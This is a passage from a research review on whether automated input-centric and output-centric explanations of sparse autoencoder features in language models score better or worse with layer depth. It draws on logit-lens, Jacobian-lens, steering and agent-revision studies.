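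$$J\mathbf{d} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Raising the feature's activation by one unit raises the logit of "primary" by 1 and that of "school" by 1.5, so the larger effect is on "school", a token for which VocabProj shows no effect. If $J$ were the identity, the true effect would be $(1, 0)$, which matches VocabProj.

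To see the effect of depth, suppose that six layers each contribute 0.25 of the 1.5, and that the same feature could sit anywhere among them:

| Layers still to come | Change in "primary" | Change in "school" | Token raised most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1.5 | school |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | tie |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | primary |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | primary |

VocabProj gives $(1, 0)$ in every row. It ranks the right token first once fewer than four layers remain, well before its numbers are right. Since the explainer receives only a list of tokens, VocabProj could start to produce good descriptions some way before the last layer.

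The numbers are invented, but the tokens come from a real feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2 2B. Arad and colleagues found that this feature projects to five spellings of "primary", but steering strongly with it makes the model repeat "school".

In a real model, $J$ also varies with the prompt. The word after "primary" may be "school" in one text and "election" in another, and the later layers will process the same direction differently in each. Gurnee and colleagues average $J$ over token positions and a thousand prompts to estimate its general tendency. An average can hide an effect that occurs only in certain contexts, and TokenChange's random prompts have the same weakness. For small changes, TokenChange should produce roughly the same list as $W_U J\mathbf{d}$ with an averaged $J$.

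The formula can fail for larger changes. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, point out that it becomes exact only as the change shrinks to zero, and that it holds over a smaller range of changes when the later layers respond less linearly. In Qwen3-8B, they found that the error of the averaged Jacobian falls as the layer gets closer to the output. So the formula is least accurate for features in early layers, where VocabProj most needs correcting. For those features, it is safer to run the model, as TokenChange does.

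### How reliable the logit lens is at different depths

Most of the evidence on this comes from applying the logit lens to whole residual-stream vectors rather than to single features. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes the logit lens's failure in early layers as well established. When the researchers used it to decode early layers, most of the top tokens were outside the thousand most frequent ones. They think this is because tens of thousands of tokens are outside that thousand. Picking tokens almost at random would produce the same pattern.

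The failure also depends on the model. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) summarizes the work that led to the tuned lens, a variant of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer. In that work, the more layers separated two residual-stream vectors, the more their statistics differed. The logit lens also favored some tokens regardless of the input, and it didn't work at all on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

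The most detailed comparison by layer is for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For every token in the vocabulary, Gurnee and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the direction the logit lens uses and the direction the Jacobian lens uses. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. The average was near zero for the first third of the model, climbed to about 0.7 between 38% and 58% of the way through, and approached 1 in the last few layers. Even at 0.7, the two lenses seldom had the same top token. On one prompt, reaching the answer "red" required the intermediate concept Mars. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but before the 58% mark it produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

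Directions found using $J$ also affect the model's behavior more. On prompts that need several steps of reasoning, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's predictions about twice as much as removing the logit lens's direction did. This supports the idea that VocabProj goes wrong in a model's middle layers because it leaves out $J$.

In the first third of the model, though, the Jacobian lens is noisy too. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the averaged Jacobian may be too crude to detect what these layers represent, or that the layers may not yet hold anything the model could put into words. If the second reason is right, many early features have no good output-centric explanation by any method. The tuned lens doesn't help either, because its correction in these layers is almost entirely a constant, the same for every input, and so can't distinguish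 one feature from another.

Applying the logit lens to a single feature in an early layer, rather than to a whole vector, may produce a coherent list of tokens that describes the feature's inputs well but its outputs poorly. Arad and colleagues defended using the logit lens in early layers by noting that many features in layers 0 and 1 of the Gemma 2 models project to coherent sets of tokens. But those tokens are mostly the ones that activate the feature, probably because an early feature's direction is still close to the token's initial vector, which resembles the token's row in the unembedding matrix. For example, the list of spellings of "primary" is coherent, but its top five tokens don't include "school".

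### The same argument for inputs

An activation can be written in terms of the input tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ instead of the residual-stream vector:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}_i^{\mathrm{enc}} \cdot F_\ell(t_1, \dots, t_n) + b_i^{\mathrm{enc}}\right)$$

Here $F_\ell$ stands for everything the model computes up to layer $\ell$. In the first layer, the residual stream holds little more than the identity of the current token, so a feature's trigger can hardly be more complicated than a few tokens. By layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, $F_\ell$ includes 33 layers of attention and MLPs. An input-centric explanation of a feature at that depth has to describe in one sentence what all those layers compute along one direction.

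A feature in a late layer might be active wherever "school" is likely to come next, such as after "primary", "the children walked to" or "she was late for". These phrases have little in common on the surface, and there are too many like them to list, but the feature's output can be described with the single word "school".

Paulo and colleagues call this kind of feature an output feature, defined as one that causes a property of the model's output that is easy to explain in ordinary language. Their example is the "reputation" feature described earlier, feature 157 in a 131,000-feature autoencoder at layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. Its input-centric description scores 60% on detection, not far above chance.

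They give two arguments for explaining such features by their effects. First, the description is simpler, and it may stay simple even when a very capable model is working on a difficult task and the features' inputs have become too hard to describe. Second, effects are causal evidence, which steering requires. They add that, according to earlier work, such evidence is more reliable on unfamiliar kinds of text.

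The argument about causal evidence is a good reason to measure effects, but it applies equally to every layer, so it doesn't predict any change with depth. Only the argument about simplicity does, and the "reputation" feature is weaker support for it than it seems. The feature's inputs can be described briefly as "places where a word about reputation is likely to come next", which is close to how Paulo and colleagues describe them. To use that description, a scorer has to predict the next word, which is what language models are trained to do. The explainer also had a fair chance of finding it, because the activating tokens can be anywhere in the 32-token excerpts and the words that follow are usually visible. The low score may be partly due to an explainer that looked for a pattern in the marked tokens and the text before them. If so, better explainers could raise the scores of late features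 without any change in the features.

The definition also places no condition on inputs, so a feature with a simple trigger and a simple effect, like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, is an output feature too. At layer 32, Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between the fuzzing scores of input-centric descriptions and the intervention scores of output-centric ones. On average, features whose inputs were harder to describe had effects that were a little easier to describe. This fits the argument, but the correlation is weak, and data from one layer can't show whether output features become more common with depth.

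### Where the argument could fail

A feature late in the model can still have a simple trigger, such as the identity of the current token, because the residual stream carries early information forward. Arad and colleagues describe such a feature in layer 18 of Gemma-2 2B, more than two-thirds of the way through the model. It projects mainly to forms of "contact", and 87% of the tokens that activate it most strongly are also among the tokens it projects to. When they steered with it, the model wrote about "lenses", which is further down the list of projected tokens. An input-centric explanation would work well for this feature despite its depth.

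Early features can also have clear effects, but these have to be measured after the later layers have acted. A feature in layer 3 of the same model projects to "have", "has" and "had", and steering with it produced the sentence "I believe the answer been found so far". The feature promotes what comes after "have". "Been" is only tenth on the projected list, so an explainer given the list would probably describe the verb "to have". TokenChange might well find the effect. The formula is therefore a reason to distrust VocabProj in early layers, but not output-centric explanations in general.

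Early features may have more influence than late ones. Yan and colleagues measured how strongly a change at one token position affects the final vectors at that position and later ones. The total effect was largest for changes in early layers and much smaller near the output. In late layers, much of the effect was on the same position or its neighbors, where it changes the next few tokens. In early layers, the effect was spread more evenly over pairs of positions. So an early feature's effect could be large but hard to summarize, because it reaches many later tokens in different ways.

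Features in the middle layers are far from both the input and the output. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the layers between about 38% and 92% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's depth hold abstract concepts that are neither in the input nor about to appear in the output. For example, one autoencoder feature is active on phrases such as "strictly positive" and "restricted by a half-plane". Through the Jacobian lens, it projects to "limit" in several forms and languages, but the model isn't about to write "limit" there. An explainer would have to recognize that the phrases all express limits, and checking the next word wouldn't reveal this.

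The effects of these directions can also depend on the situation. In one experiment, the researchers added the Jacobian lens's direction for "lightning" to the model's activity while it read a user's message. The model mentioned lightning only at the point in its reply where it reported what thought it had detected. The output test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, which has the model continue three short prompts, could easily miss an effect like this.

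Many features don't fit the argument at any depth. Gurnee and colleagues projected autoencoder features through the Jacobian lens and measured how concentrated each projection was on a few tokens. After they set aside features that mostly promote the next token, those with clearly concentrated projections peaked at about 15% of all features in the autoencoder. Features with diffuse projections tended to do grammatical or bookkeeping work. One is active on the loop variable in code that counts down, and another on the first digit of a page range in a citation. Both triggers are easy to describe, but the features' top tokens have no apparent connection to them. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) similarly reports that function vectors, directions that make a model perform a task, can steer a model even though projecting them onto the vocabulary doesn't reveal what they do. If most features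 are like this, the kind of feature may matter more than the layer it is in.

### What the argument predicts

If VocabProj fails because it leaves out $J$, its descriptions should do better on the output test as depth increases. TokenChange includes the later layers, so it should outperform VocabProj in early layers, and the gap should disappear toward the end. If TokenChange also does badly in early layers, the projection isn't the main problem, and the effects of early features must be too diffuse, too dependent on context or too far from single words for either method to describe.

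MaxAct's descriptions should fit a feature's inputs less well as $F_\ell$ gets longer. This decline may be hard to see on the lenient input test but easier to see when the wrong answers are near misses. A decline alone wouldn't confirm the argument, because late features might just be less coherent. Separating the two possibilities requires scoring the same features on their outputs. Output features should score well on that test, while incoherent features should score badly on both inputs and outputs.

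Comparing tokens directly is a way to check this without depending on how well an explainer writes. In early layers, the tokens a feature projects to should mostly be the ones that activate it. In late layers, they should be the ones the model produces when someone amplifies the feature. If the effect of depth comes from distance to the input and the output, both matches should be weak in the middle layers.

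## How do the scores of input-centric explanations change with depth?

The first explanation scores for every layer of a language model were for neurons rather than features. They come from OpenAI's use of GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, note that these scores were mostly low and got lower with depth.

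This may be partly because the explanations were for single neurons, and a layer can contain things that are easy to describe but don't line up with single neurons. OpenAI looked for such things in layer 10. It started with a random combination of neurons, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the combination to fit the explanation better, and repeated the last two steps. The resulting combinations scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's own neurons. Because this procedure can favor combinations that are easy to explain, 0.718 isn't an estimate for a typical direction in that layer. But GPT-4 could describe much more of the layer than you would expect from its neurons' scores.

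Scores can fall with depth for features too. Atkinson and Feucht describe SASC (Summarize and Score), a method that other researchers applied to sparse dictionary features from BERT, an older Google language model. Sparse dictionaries were a forerunner of today's autoencoders. A language model summarized the phrases that most activated a feature, then wrote new text from its summary. The score was the number of standard deviations by which the new text raised the feature's activation, and it fell in later layers. However, SASC works from short phrases, which can't reveal a trigger that depends on an earlier sentence. If later layers have more such triggers, SASC scores would be lower there even when a good description exists.

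### Layer-by-layer scores for autoencoder features

Paulo and colleagues found no such decline in Gemma 2 9B. They scored about 300 features per layer on fuzzing and detection, using residual-stream autoencoders with 131,000 features each. The earliest layers had the lowest scores, and after the first few layers the median stayed about the same to the end of the model. Past those early layers, a description's score depends much more on the feature than on the layer. In a sample of over 500 features, the median description scored 76% on fuzzing, compared with 51% for random descriptions, and the middle half of the features ranged from 67% to 86%.

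The low scores in early layers are surprising, because those features should have the simplest triggers. Some of the descriptions are vague. One layer 0 feature got the description "proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", which scored 68% and 56% on the two tests. Another layer 0 feature, for adjectives of expertise such as "skilled" and "qualified", scored 88% and 83%. Liu and colleagues observed that layer 0 features often respond to pieces of words, capital letters or punctuation. An explainer that describes text by its meaning could easily miss such a pattern and output "nouns" instead.

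*Efficient Training of Sparse Autoencoders for Large Language Models via Layer Groups* (Ghilardi, Belotti and Molinari, 2024) reports fuzzing and detection scores for 64 features per autoencoder in three small Pythia models. The scores are averaged over layers, so they don't show a trend with depth. But one autoencoder trained on a few neighboring layers scored almost the same as separate autoencoders for each layer. Neighboring layers therefore seem to share many features, which makes it reasonable to test a handful of layers instead of all of them. The last layer is an exception, and the paper leaves it out because its activity in Pythia 160M was unlike that of any other layer.

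Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, tested layers 3, 7, 11 and 23 in three models. SAGE is an agent that proposes several explanations of a feature, writes sentences to test them, and revises them according to the activations it gets. Han and colleagues compared it with Neuronpedia's usual method, which writes one explanation from the top texts, and used GPT-5 for both. One of their two scores is simulation. The other is generative accuracy, for which a language model writes new sentences from the description. A sentence counts as a success if it raises the feature above half of the highest activation in its top ten texts. The first number in each cell below is Neuronpedia's generative accuracy and the second is SAGE's:

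| Layer | Gemma-2 2B | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.26 → 0.59 | 0.22 → 0.54 |
| 7 | 0.30 → 0.80 | 0.57 → 0.77 | 0.25 → 0.54 |
| 11 | 0.36 → 0.56 | 0.30 → 0.52 | 0.12 → 0.23 |
| 23 | 0.28 → 0.56 | 0.12 → 0.67 | 0.09 → 0.28 |

Neuronpedia's explanations do worst at layer 23 in all three models. SAGE's do worst at layer 11, which ties with layer 23 in Gemma. Simulation scores change much less. Neuronpedia's are between 0.52 and 0.70 with no steady trend, and Han and colleagues conclude that simulation is stable across depth for both methods. That's doubtful for SAGE. Its simulation score is highest at layer 3 in every model, and in Gemma it falls from 0.83 to 0.67.

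All of these numbers are imprecise because Han and colleagues sampled only ten features per layer. If most features have a generative accuracy near 0 or near 1, an average over ten of them can be off by 0.25 or more in either direction. Layer 23 is also the last layer of GPT-OSS-20B but only two-thirds of the way through Qwen3-4B, so its relative depth differs between models.

One Qwen feature shows how a description can do well on existing texts and still fail on new ones. Neuronpedia describes this layer 23 feature as responding to English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tried "won't" and "don't" and got no activation, because the feature responds only to "can't". Someone given Neuronpedia's description could probably spot the active tokens in texts where the feature is active, but most sentences they wrote from it would not activate the feature.

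### SAEExplainer

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, trained an explainer to write descriptions that activate the feature, then checked its descriptions against both inputs and outputs at five depths. The explainer is the instruction-tuned version of the model under study. The researchers add the feature's decoder direction to the explainer's residual stream at a placeholder in the prompt, and the explainer writes a description from that, without being given any texts on which the feature is active.

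Training has two stages. The explainer first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's descriptions, using 10,000 features for each of the main Gemma-2 9B layers. Then it writes six candidate descriptions for each of 5,000 other features, and a second language model writes four short texts from each candidate. The score of a candidate $e$ is the highest activation that any of its texts $\mathcal{T}(e)$ produces:

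$$s(e) = \max_{t \in \mathcal{T}(e)} a_t$$

The highest-scoring candidate becomes the preferred description. He and colleagues pair it with the best candidate that scores at least 15% lower, so the rejected description is usually plausible too. Direct preference optimization, a standard training method, then makes the explainer more likely to write the preferred description and less likely to write the rejected one. They run the second stage twice, with new candidates the second time.

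SAEExplainer's descriptions are input-centric, even though the explainer works from the decoder direction, because its reward doesn't depend on what the feature does to the model's output. The descriptions are good at capturing what activates a feature. For one feature in layer 31 of Gemma-2 9B, Neuronpedia's description was about web development, and a text written from it didn't activate the feature. SAEExplainer described references to the Dart programming language and named some of its components. A text written from that description produced an activation of 135.5, above the maximum of 80.6 that Neuronpedia had recorded for the feature. Three annotators also used the descriptions to choose which of two similar texts activated a feature. Across 50 features, they were right about 44 times with SAEExplainer's descriptions and 31 times with Neuronpedia's default ones, compared with 25 for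 guessing.

He and colleagues tested SAEExplainer on layers 4, 12, 20, 29 and 37 of Gemma-2 9B, which they give as 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the model's depth. They measured generative accuracy and scores on Gur-Arieh and colleagues' input and output tests. All three scores were highest at 30% depth and dipped at 50%. The input score then rose back above 80% at 70% and 90% depth, while the output score kept falling and was lowest at 90% depth.

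The dip at 50% depth is fairly small. In the study's main results, SAEExplainer passed the input test for 77% of 300 features at layer 20 and 84% at layer 31, each give or take four or five points. Training adds a little more noise. Four runs at layer 29 scored between 75% and 79% on the same 100 features, although these runs used only 5,000 features in the first stage. The dip probably isn't peculiar to SAEExplainer. He and colleagues also tested four other sets of descriptions, including those GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for Neuronpedia, and all four did worse on the input test at layer 20 than at layer 31.

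In Gemma-2 27B the dip is much deeper. Between layers 10 and 22, SAEExplainer fell from 83% to 51% on the input test and from 68% to 38% on the output test. The other four sets of descriptions fell by 26 to 31 points on the input test. At layer 22, all five scored between 33% and 40% on the output test, where random guessing would score 33%. He and colleagues suggest that larger models may have features of a different granularity and activations on a different scale. But since every method did poorly on both tests, the cause may also be that particular autoencoder or how well steering works at that layer. Testing a second autoencoder at the same layer would help separate these possibilities.

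The divergence at the end of the model is easier to interpret. A description can correctly say what activates a feature and still fail the output test because it misses what the feature promotes, as with the business feature that promotes "war". The falling score suggests that such mismatches are more common at 90% depth than at 30%.

He and colleagues conclude that the influence of deep features on the model's predictions is harder to work out. That is true of SAEExplainer, but its training never rewarded it for describing this influence. They didn't try output-centric explanations of these features, so the result doesn't show that the effects of late features are hard to describe. Testing that would require giving the same judge VocabProj or TokenChange descriptions of the same layer 37 features. If those passed much more often, the low score would be due to the kind of description.

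There is some evidence that rewarding activation itself lowers accuracy on outputs. When He and colleagues increased the number of candidates per feature from two to ten at layer 12, generative accuracy rose and the output test score fell. They think a larger pool favors descriptions that activate the feature strongly but have a narrower meaning. Still, rewarding activation was better on both tests than only imitating Neuronpedia. In layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, the first round of preference training added 20 points on the input test and 5 on the output test.

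The divergence also hasn't been confirmed outside the Gemma models. In Llama, SAEExplainer's output test score was 76% at layer 15 and 77% at layer 25. Layer 25 is about 80% of the way through the model, so a fall in the last few layers could have gone unnoticed.

### Why the results differ

Input scores fall with depth in some of these studies, stay flat in others, and dip in the middle layers in SAEExplainer's. The choice of model can't fully explain this, because Paulo and colleagues and He and colleagues both studied the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B. The design of the autoencoder probably doesn't either. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which describes the autoencoders both teams used, reports human ratings and simulation scores for three designs at layers 9, 20 and 31, and the designs differed little. The two teams used dictionaries of different sizes, with 131,000 and 16,000 features, but the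 difference in how they scored descriptions probably matters more.

The results from SAEExplainer's comparison make it possible to check this, because He and colleagues applied several scores to the same descriptions. These are the figures for the ones that GPT-5 wrote from activating texts:

| Model | Layer | Depth | Input test | Generative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 20 | 50% | 77% | 39% |
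| Gemma-2 9B | 31 | 76% | 86% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 50% | 63% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25 | 81% | 77% | 47% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 10 | 24% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 22 | 50% | 47% | 19% |

In Llama, all five sets of descriptions gain 7 to 14 points on the input test with depth but lose 6 to 9 points on generative accuracy. Slight activation can be enough to pass the input test, while generative accuracy requires half of the feature's maximum activation. It seems that in layer 25 more descriptions get close enough to the trigger to produce some activation, but fewer sentences produce a strong one. Whether explanations get worse with depth in this model therefore depends on how strong an activation is required.

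Stricter scores don't always fall with depth. In Gemma-2 9B, generative accuracy rises between layers 20 and 31 for all five sets of descriptions, whereas Neuronpedia's scores in the SAGE study were lowest at the deepest layer tested. The SAGE results come from other models and very few features, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other. But together they only weakly support the idea that triggers become steadily harder to describe.

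Two scores for the same feature can also differ widely. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) measures how often a feature activates on new texts written to resemble those that activate it. Eight features scored above 0.9 on automated interpretability but zero on sensitivity. Three of them may have scored zero because the new texts began with the passage meant to activate the feature. Other features had high sensitivity but low interpretability scores, though most of them seemed interpretable when the researchers examined them.

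*CE-Bench* (2025) finds a different pattern. Of layers 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, layers 10 and 15 score highest, around the depth where SAEExplainer's scores dip. But CE-Bench measures how features respond to contrasting texts, not how good their written descriptions are, and it takes the maximum over features to get one number for the whole autoencoder. Most features score low, so a few very responsive ones determine the result. A middle layer could have some unusually clear features while most of its features are hard to describe.

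Scores also depend on what the dictionary is trained on. The Qwen features in the SAGE study come from transcoders, which learn to predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing a vector. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that transcoder features score higher on detection and fuzzing than autoencoder features. Yet the Qwen features have the lowest generative accuracy of the three models at nearly every layer. Either Qwen's features are harder to describe for some other reason, or transcoders' advantage on detection and fuzzing doesn't carry over to generative accuracy. In Llama 3.1 8B, Paulo and colleagues found only a small difference between residual-stream and MLP autoencoders, with median fuzzing scores of 81% and 79%.

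Finally, some of the decline in the older results may be due to weak explainers. Neuronpedia's default descriptions come from GPT-4o mini. When GPT-5 wrote them instead, scores on the input test improved at every layer that He and colleagues tested, and in each model they improved more at the deeper of the two layers. In Llama, the gain was 14 points at layer 15 and 21 points at layer 25. In the two Gemma models, the gains at the two layers differed by only two or three points, which could be chance. SAGE's largest improvement over Neuronpedia was also in the deepest layer, the last layer of GPT-OSS-20B, where generative accuracy rose from 0.12 to 0.67. Many late features may have triggers that a better explainer can describe.

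## Do output-centric explanations work better for later layers?

Simple output-centric explanations fit better in later layers. Three groups of researchers found this in Google's Gemma-2 models, each with a different scoring method. But one group had an agent test and revise its explanations, and after revision the early layers scored about as well as the late ones. So the effects of early features may be harder to find but not much harder to describe.

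### Averages over all layers

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the largest comparison. They drew 40 features at random from each layer of each dictionary, which gave them 4,160 features from Gemma-2 2B, 2,560 from Llama 3.1 8B and 2,880 from GPT-2 small. The Gemma dictionaries have 16,000 or 65,000 features each. Half of them reconstruct the residual stream and half reconstruct the output of an MLP. The table gives the share of Gemma descriptions that passed the output test, where guessing would score 33%:

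| Evidence given to the explainer | Residual stream | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 49.2% | 35.1% |
| VocabProj | 56.5% | 37.2% |
| TokenChange | 54.9% | 40.3% |
| MaxAct and VocabProj | 52.0% | 38.6% |
| MaxAct and TokenChange | 61.9% | 46.2% |
| VocabProj and TokenChange | 63.0% | 46.6% |
| All three | 64.9% | 48.7% |
| All three, as separate descriptions joined together | 66.9% | 49.9% |

Each figure has a 95% confidence interval of about ±2 points. For residual-stream features, both output-centric methods beat MaxAct, and the margins are unlikely to be due to chance. The differences look larger after correcting for lucky guesses, when about 24% of the MaxAct descriptions, 35% of the VocabProj ones and half of the joined ones still count as successful. For MLP features, MaxAct's score is barely distinguishable from guessing.

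MaxAct does better on the input test, where its explanations passed for 57% of the residual-stream features, compared with 53% for VocabProj and TokenChange combined. Adding either output-centric method to MaxAct raised its score to 67%, and a combination of methods did best on the output test too. But extra evidence doesn't always help, since an explainer given activating texts along with the VocabProj tokens did worse on the output test than one given only the tokens.

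For some of the other dictionaries, the output-centric methods had little or no advantage. On the MLP dictionaries of Llama 3.1 8B, MaxAct had an output score of 50%, VocabProj 48% and TokenChange 53%. On GPT-2's residual stream, all three scored between 42% and 45%. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the GPT-2 results as noisier and suggest the reason is that the model is small and fairly weak.

They also tested 2,560 MLP neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for which the research organization Transluce had published descriptions. Transluce used a more thorough input-centric method, which writes several candidate descriptions and keeps the one with the best simulation score. Its descriptions passed the input test 90% of the time, four percentage points more than ordinary MaxAct. On the output test they reached 39%, against 37% for MaxAct and 46% for VocabProj, which no combination of methods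 beat. The more thorough search for input descriptions therefore did little to improve output scores.

### Residual stream and MLP

Output scores are lower for MLP features than for residual-stream features in all three models with autoencoders. With MaxAct and TokenChange combined, residual-stream and MLP features scored 62% and 46% in Gemma, 68% and 49% in Llama, and 47% and 40% in GPT-2. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that MLP features may be harder to steer with because each MLP changes the residual stream only gradually. But they matched the steering strengths by KL divergence, so MLP features changed the predictions about as much as residual-stream features did. The changes from MLP features must therefore have been harder to describe.

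Residual-stream and MLP features also differ in how closely their output tokens match their inputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma features listed as dead because they had never activated on Neuronpedia's sample of text. For each feature, they made 1,600 prompts from the tokens listed by VocabProj and TokenChange. A language model wrote some as sentences, and the rest were random strings of the listed tokens. The prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream features at least once, but only 9% of the MLP features. In nearly three-quarters of the successful cases, a single listed token at the start of a text was enough.

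This helps explain why output-centric descriptions do fairly well on the input test for the residual stream. The tokens a residual-stream feature promotes or suppresses often also activate it. This is much rarer for MLP features, and the combination of VocabProj and TokenChange passed the input test only 24% of the time. The researchers don't split the dead features by layer, so the experiment can't show whether the overlap is greatest in early layers.

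### VocabProj from early to late layers

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that VocabProj does worse on the output test in early layers and gradually improves with depth. Liu and colleagues observed that the projection gets closer to the real effect of steering in deeper layers. Both findings fit the idea that VocabProj errs because it skips the layers after the feature.

This finding doesn't show that output-centric explanations overtake input-centric ones only late in the model, because that also depends on how MaxAct's output scores change with depth. VocabProj could improve steadily and still be ahead of MaxAct at every layer, or it could start far behind and finish far ahead. Both are compatible with its average lead of seven points on Gemma's residual stream. If the two methods were level over the first half of the layers, for example, VocabProj would have to lead by about 15 points over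 the second half.

Finding the crossover, if there is one, would take more data. Each group of five neighboring layers in Gemma-2 2B has 400 residual-stream features in the comparison, so each method's score for a group is uncertain by about five points either way. A seven-point lead could easily disappear or double by chance. SAEExplainer's output scores fall in late layers, which suggests that input-centric descriptions get worse at predicting outputs near the end of a model. That would widen any lead output-centric descriptions have there, but the result is for Gemma-2 9B and a different explainer.

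TokenChange can test the explanation for VocabProj's weak results in early layers. If that explanation is right, TokenChange should score higher than VocabProj over the whole model, because it runs the later layers. It scored 1.6 points lower for Gemma's residual stream, which is within the margin of error, and three points higher for the MLP dictionaries. Either TokenChange has little advantage in early layers or something else cancels it out. This might be because its explainer received only 20 tokens from each end of the list, while VocabProj's received 50, or because TokenChange steers on random prompts, where an early feature may not have its usual effect.

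### Intervention scores

Paulo and colleagues steered each feature in texts where it is active, which avoids both the projection and the random prompts. They computed the average intervention score at each layer of Gemma 2 9B, using dictionaries of 131,000 residual-stream features and several steering strengths. The scores were low in early layers and higher in later ones. The researchers think this is probably because later layers are closer to the model's output.

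Closeness to the output can't be the whole reason, because the features of the control autoencoder, which has random directions, had no interpretable effects even in late layers. Those features were just as close to the output as trained features in the same layers, so a late feature must also point in a meaningful direction for its effects to be interpretable.

The low scores in early layers are harder to explain than VocabProj's. The descriptions are based on measured effects, so they don't leave out the later layers. Weak steering isn't the cause either, because the researchers matched the steering strengths. The effects of early features might be too diffuse for a short description. But the procedure is also limited, since a small model writes one description from ten prompts and the scorer reads at most eight tokens of new text. Yan and colleagues found that changes in early layers spread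 more evenly over later positions, so eight tokens may be too few for an early feature's effect to become obvious.

These scores also bear on whether output-centric explanations succeed on the features that input-centric ones miss. Paulo and colleagues found little correlation between fuzzing and intervention scores at layer 41, the last layer, and they don't know why. If late layers contained more and more features with complicated inputs and simple outputs, one might expect the slight negative correlation at layer 32 to be stronger by layer 41. They found little correlation in early layers either, but the intervention scores there were uniformly too low for a pattern to appear.

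### An agent that revises its explanations

The most detailed figures by layer come from Liu and colleagues' DAFI study, published in September 2026. It covers 250 residual-stream features from Gemma-2 2B, 50 from each of layers 0, 6, 12, 18 and 24.

For each feature, the agent starts with texts that activate it and describes what triggers it. The agent then steers the feature in up to five such texts, normally at the token where the feature is most active, and records which tokens' logits rise and fall. It uses these changes to describe the feature's effect on the output. Finally, it writes a sentence connecting the two descriptions, for example that text about cats makes the model more likely to use affectionate words. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro does the writing and the main scoring.

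When a score is too low, the agent looks for the cause and changes one part of the procedure. For example, if the output description misses promoted tokens, the agent can include more tokens in the evidence, steer in different texts or rewrite the description. It then repeats only the affected steps. The agent continues until all three parts pass, progress stalls or it reaches ten rounds, then keeps the best complete set of descriptions. Most features needed few rounds, with an average of 2.9, and only eight used all ten.

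The first description of one layer 18 feature failed every test because it mixed words for adding with words for supplements. After five rounds, the agent had narrowed the description to words such as "added" and "append" in several languages, and excluded "extra" and "supplementary". The new output description scored 0.934.

Liu and colleagues also ran TokenChange on 100 of the features, 20 from each layer. The table gives the average DAFI Output score, for which the pass mark is 0.5:

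| Layer | TokenChange (100 features) | DAFI, revised (same 100) | DAFI, first attempt (250 features) | DAFI, revised (same 250) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.108 | 0.637 | 0.230 | 0.682 |
| 6 | 0.270 | 0.651 | 0.313 | 0.714 |
| 12 | 0.194 | 0.617 | 0.276 | 0.664 |
| 18 | 0.355 | 0.696 | 0.338 | 0.719 |
| 24 | 0.461 | 0.733 | 0.468 | 0.697 |

TokenChange scores over four times as high at layer 24 as at layer 0, and DAFI's first attempt scores about twice as high. Both scores dip at layer 12, where Liu and colleagues say the effects on output tokens are still indirect. The dip could also be chance. If the scores of individual features have a standard deviation of about 0.3, an average over 20 features is uncertain by 0.13 either way, which is more than the dip but much less than the overall rise.

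After revision, the trend is almost gone. Layers 0 and 24 differ by only 0.015 over the 250 features, and layer 18 scores highest. A difference of about 0.1 remains in the smaller sample, but it may not be meaningful with only 20 features per layer. Revision raised layer 0's average by 0.45 and layer 24's by 0.23.

TokenChange includes the later layers and still does badly at layer 0, which suggests that leaving those layers out isn't the only cause of VocabProj's early problems. Early features can also have effects that can be put into words. One layer 0 feature is active on file names, and the agent found that it promotes words for file operations and formats, such as "open", "sort" and "docx". Explaining early features seems to require better evidence and more than one attempt.

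The choice of texts to steer on may partly explain this. Neither TokenChange nor DAFI's first attempt involves any revision, and they score almost the same at layer 24, but DAFI's first attempt scores twice as high at layer 0. The comparison is rough because the two samples overlap but aren't identical. Still, TokenChange was designed for random prompts, while the score is based on the tokens that change in texts where the feature is active. TokenChange's descriptions may therefore have to predict effects in a setting its explainer had no evidence about. This would lower scores most in early layers if the effects there depend more on context.

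### How much of the improvement is real?

DAFI revises its descriptions using the same score that the comparison reports. It also has some control over the evidence, because it can choose different texts or steer at a different token or with a different strength. A high score after revision means that the agent found conditions in which it could describe the feature's effect, but the description may not hold in texts the agent didn't try.

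The pass mark also matters. The agent keeps working on a low Output score until it reaches 0.5, but has no reason to improve one that already passes. This narrows the gap between layers whatever the features are like. Liu and colleagues report how many features would pass all three tests with other pass marks for the Output score, and the numbers suggest that many scores stop just above the line:

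| Output score needed to pass | Features that pass all three tests, out of 250 |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 202 |
| 0.5 | 200 |
| 0.6 | 157 |

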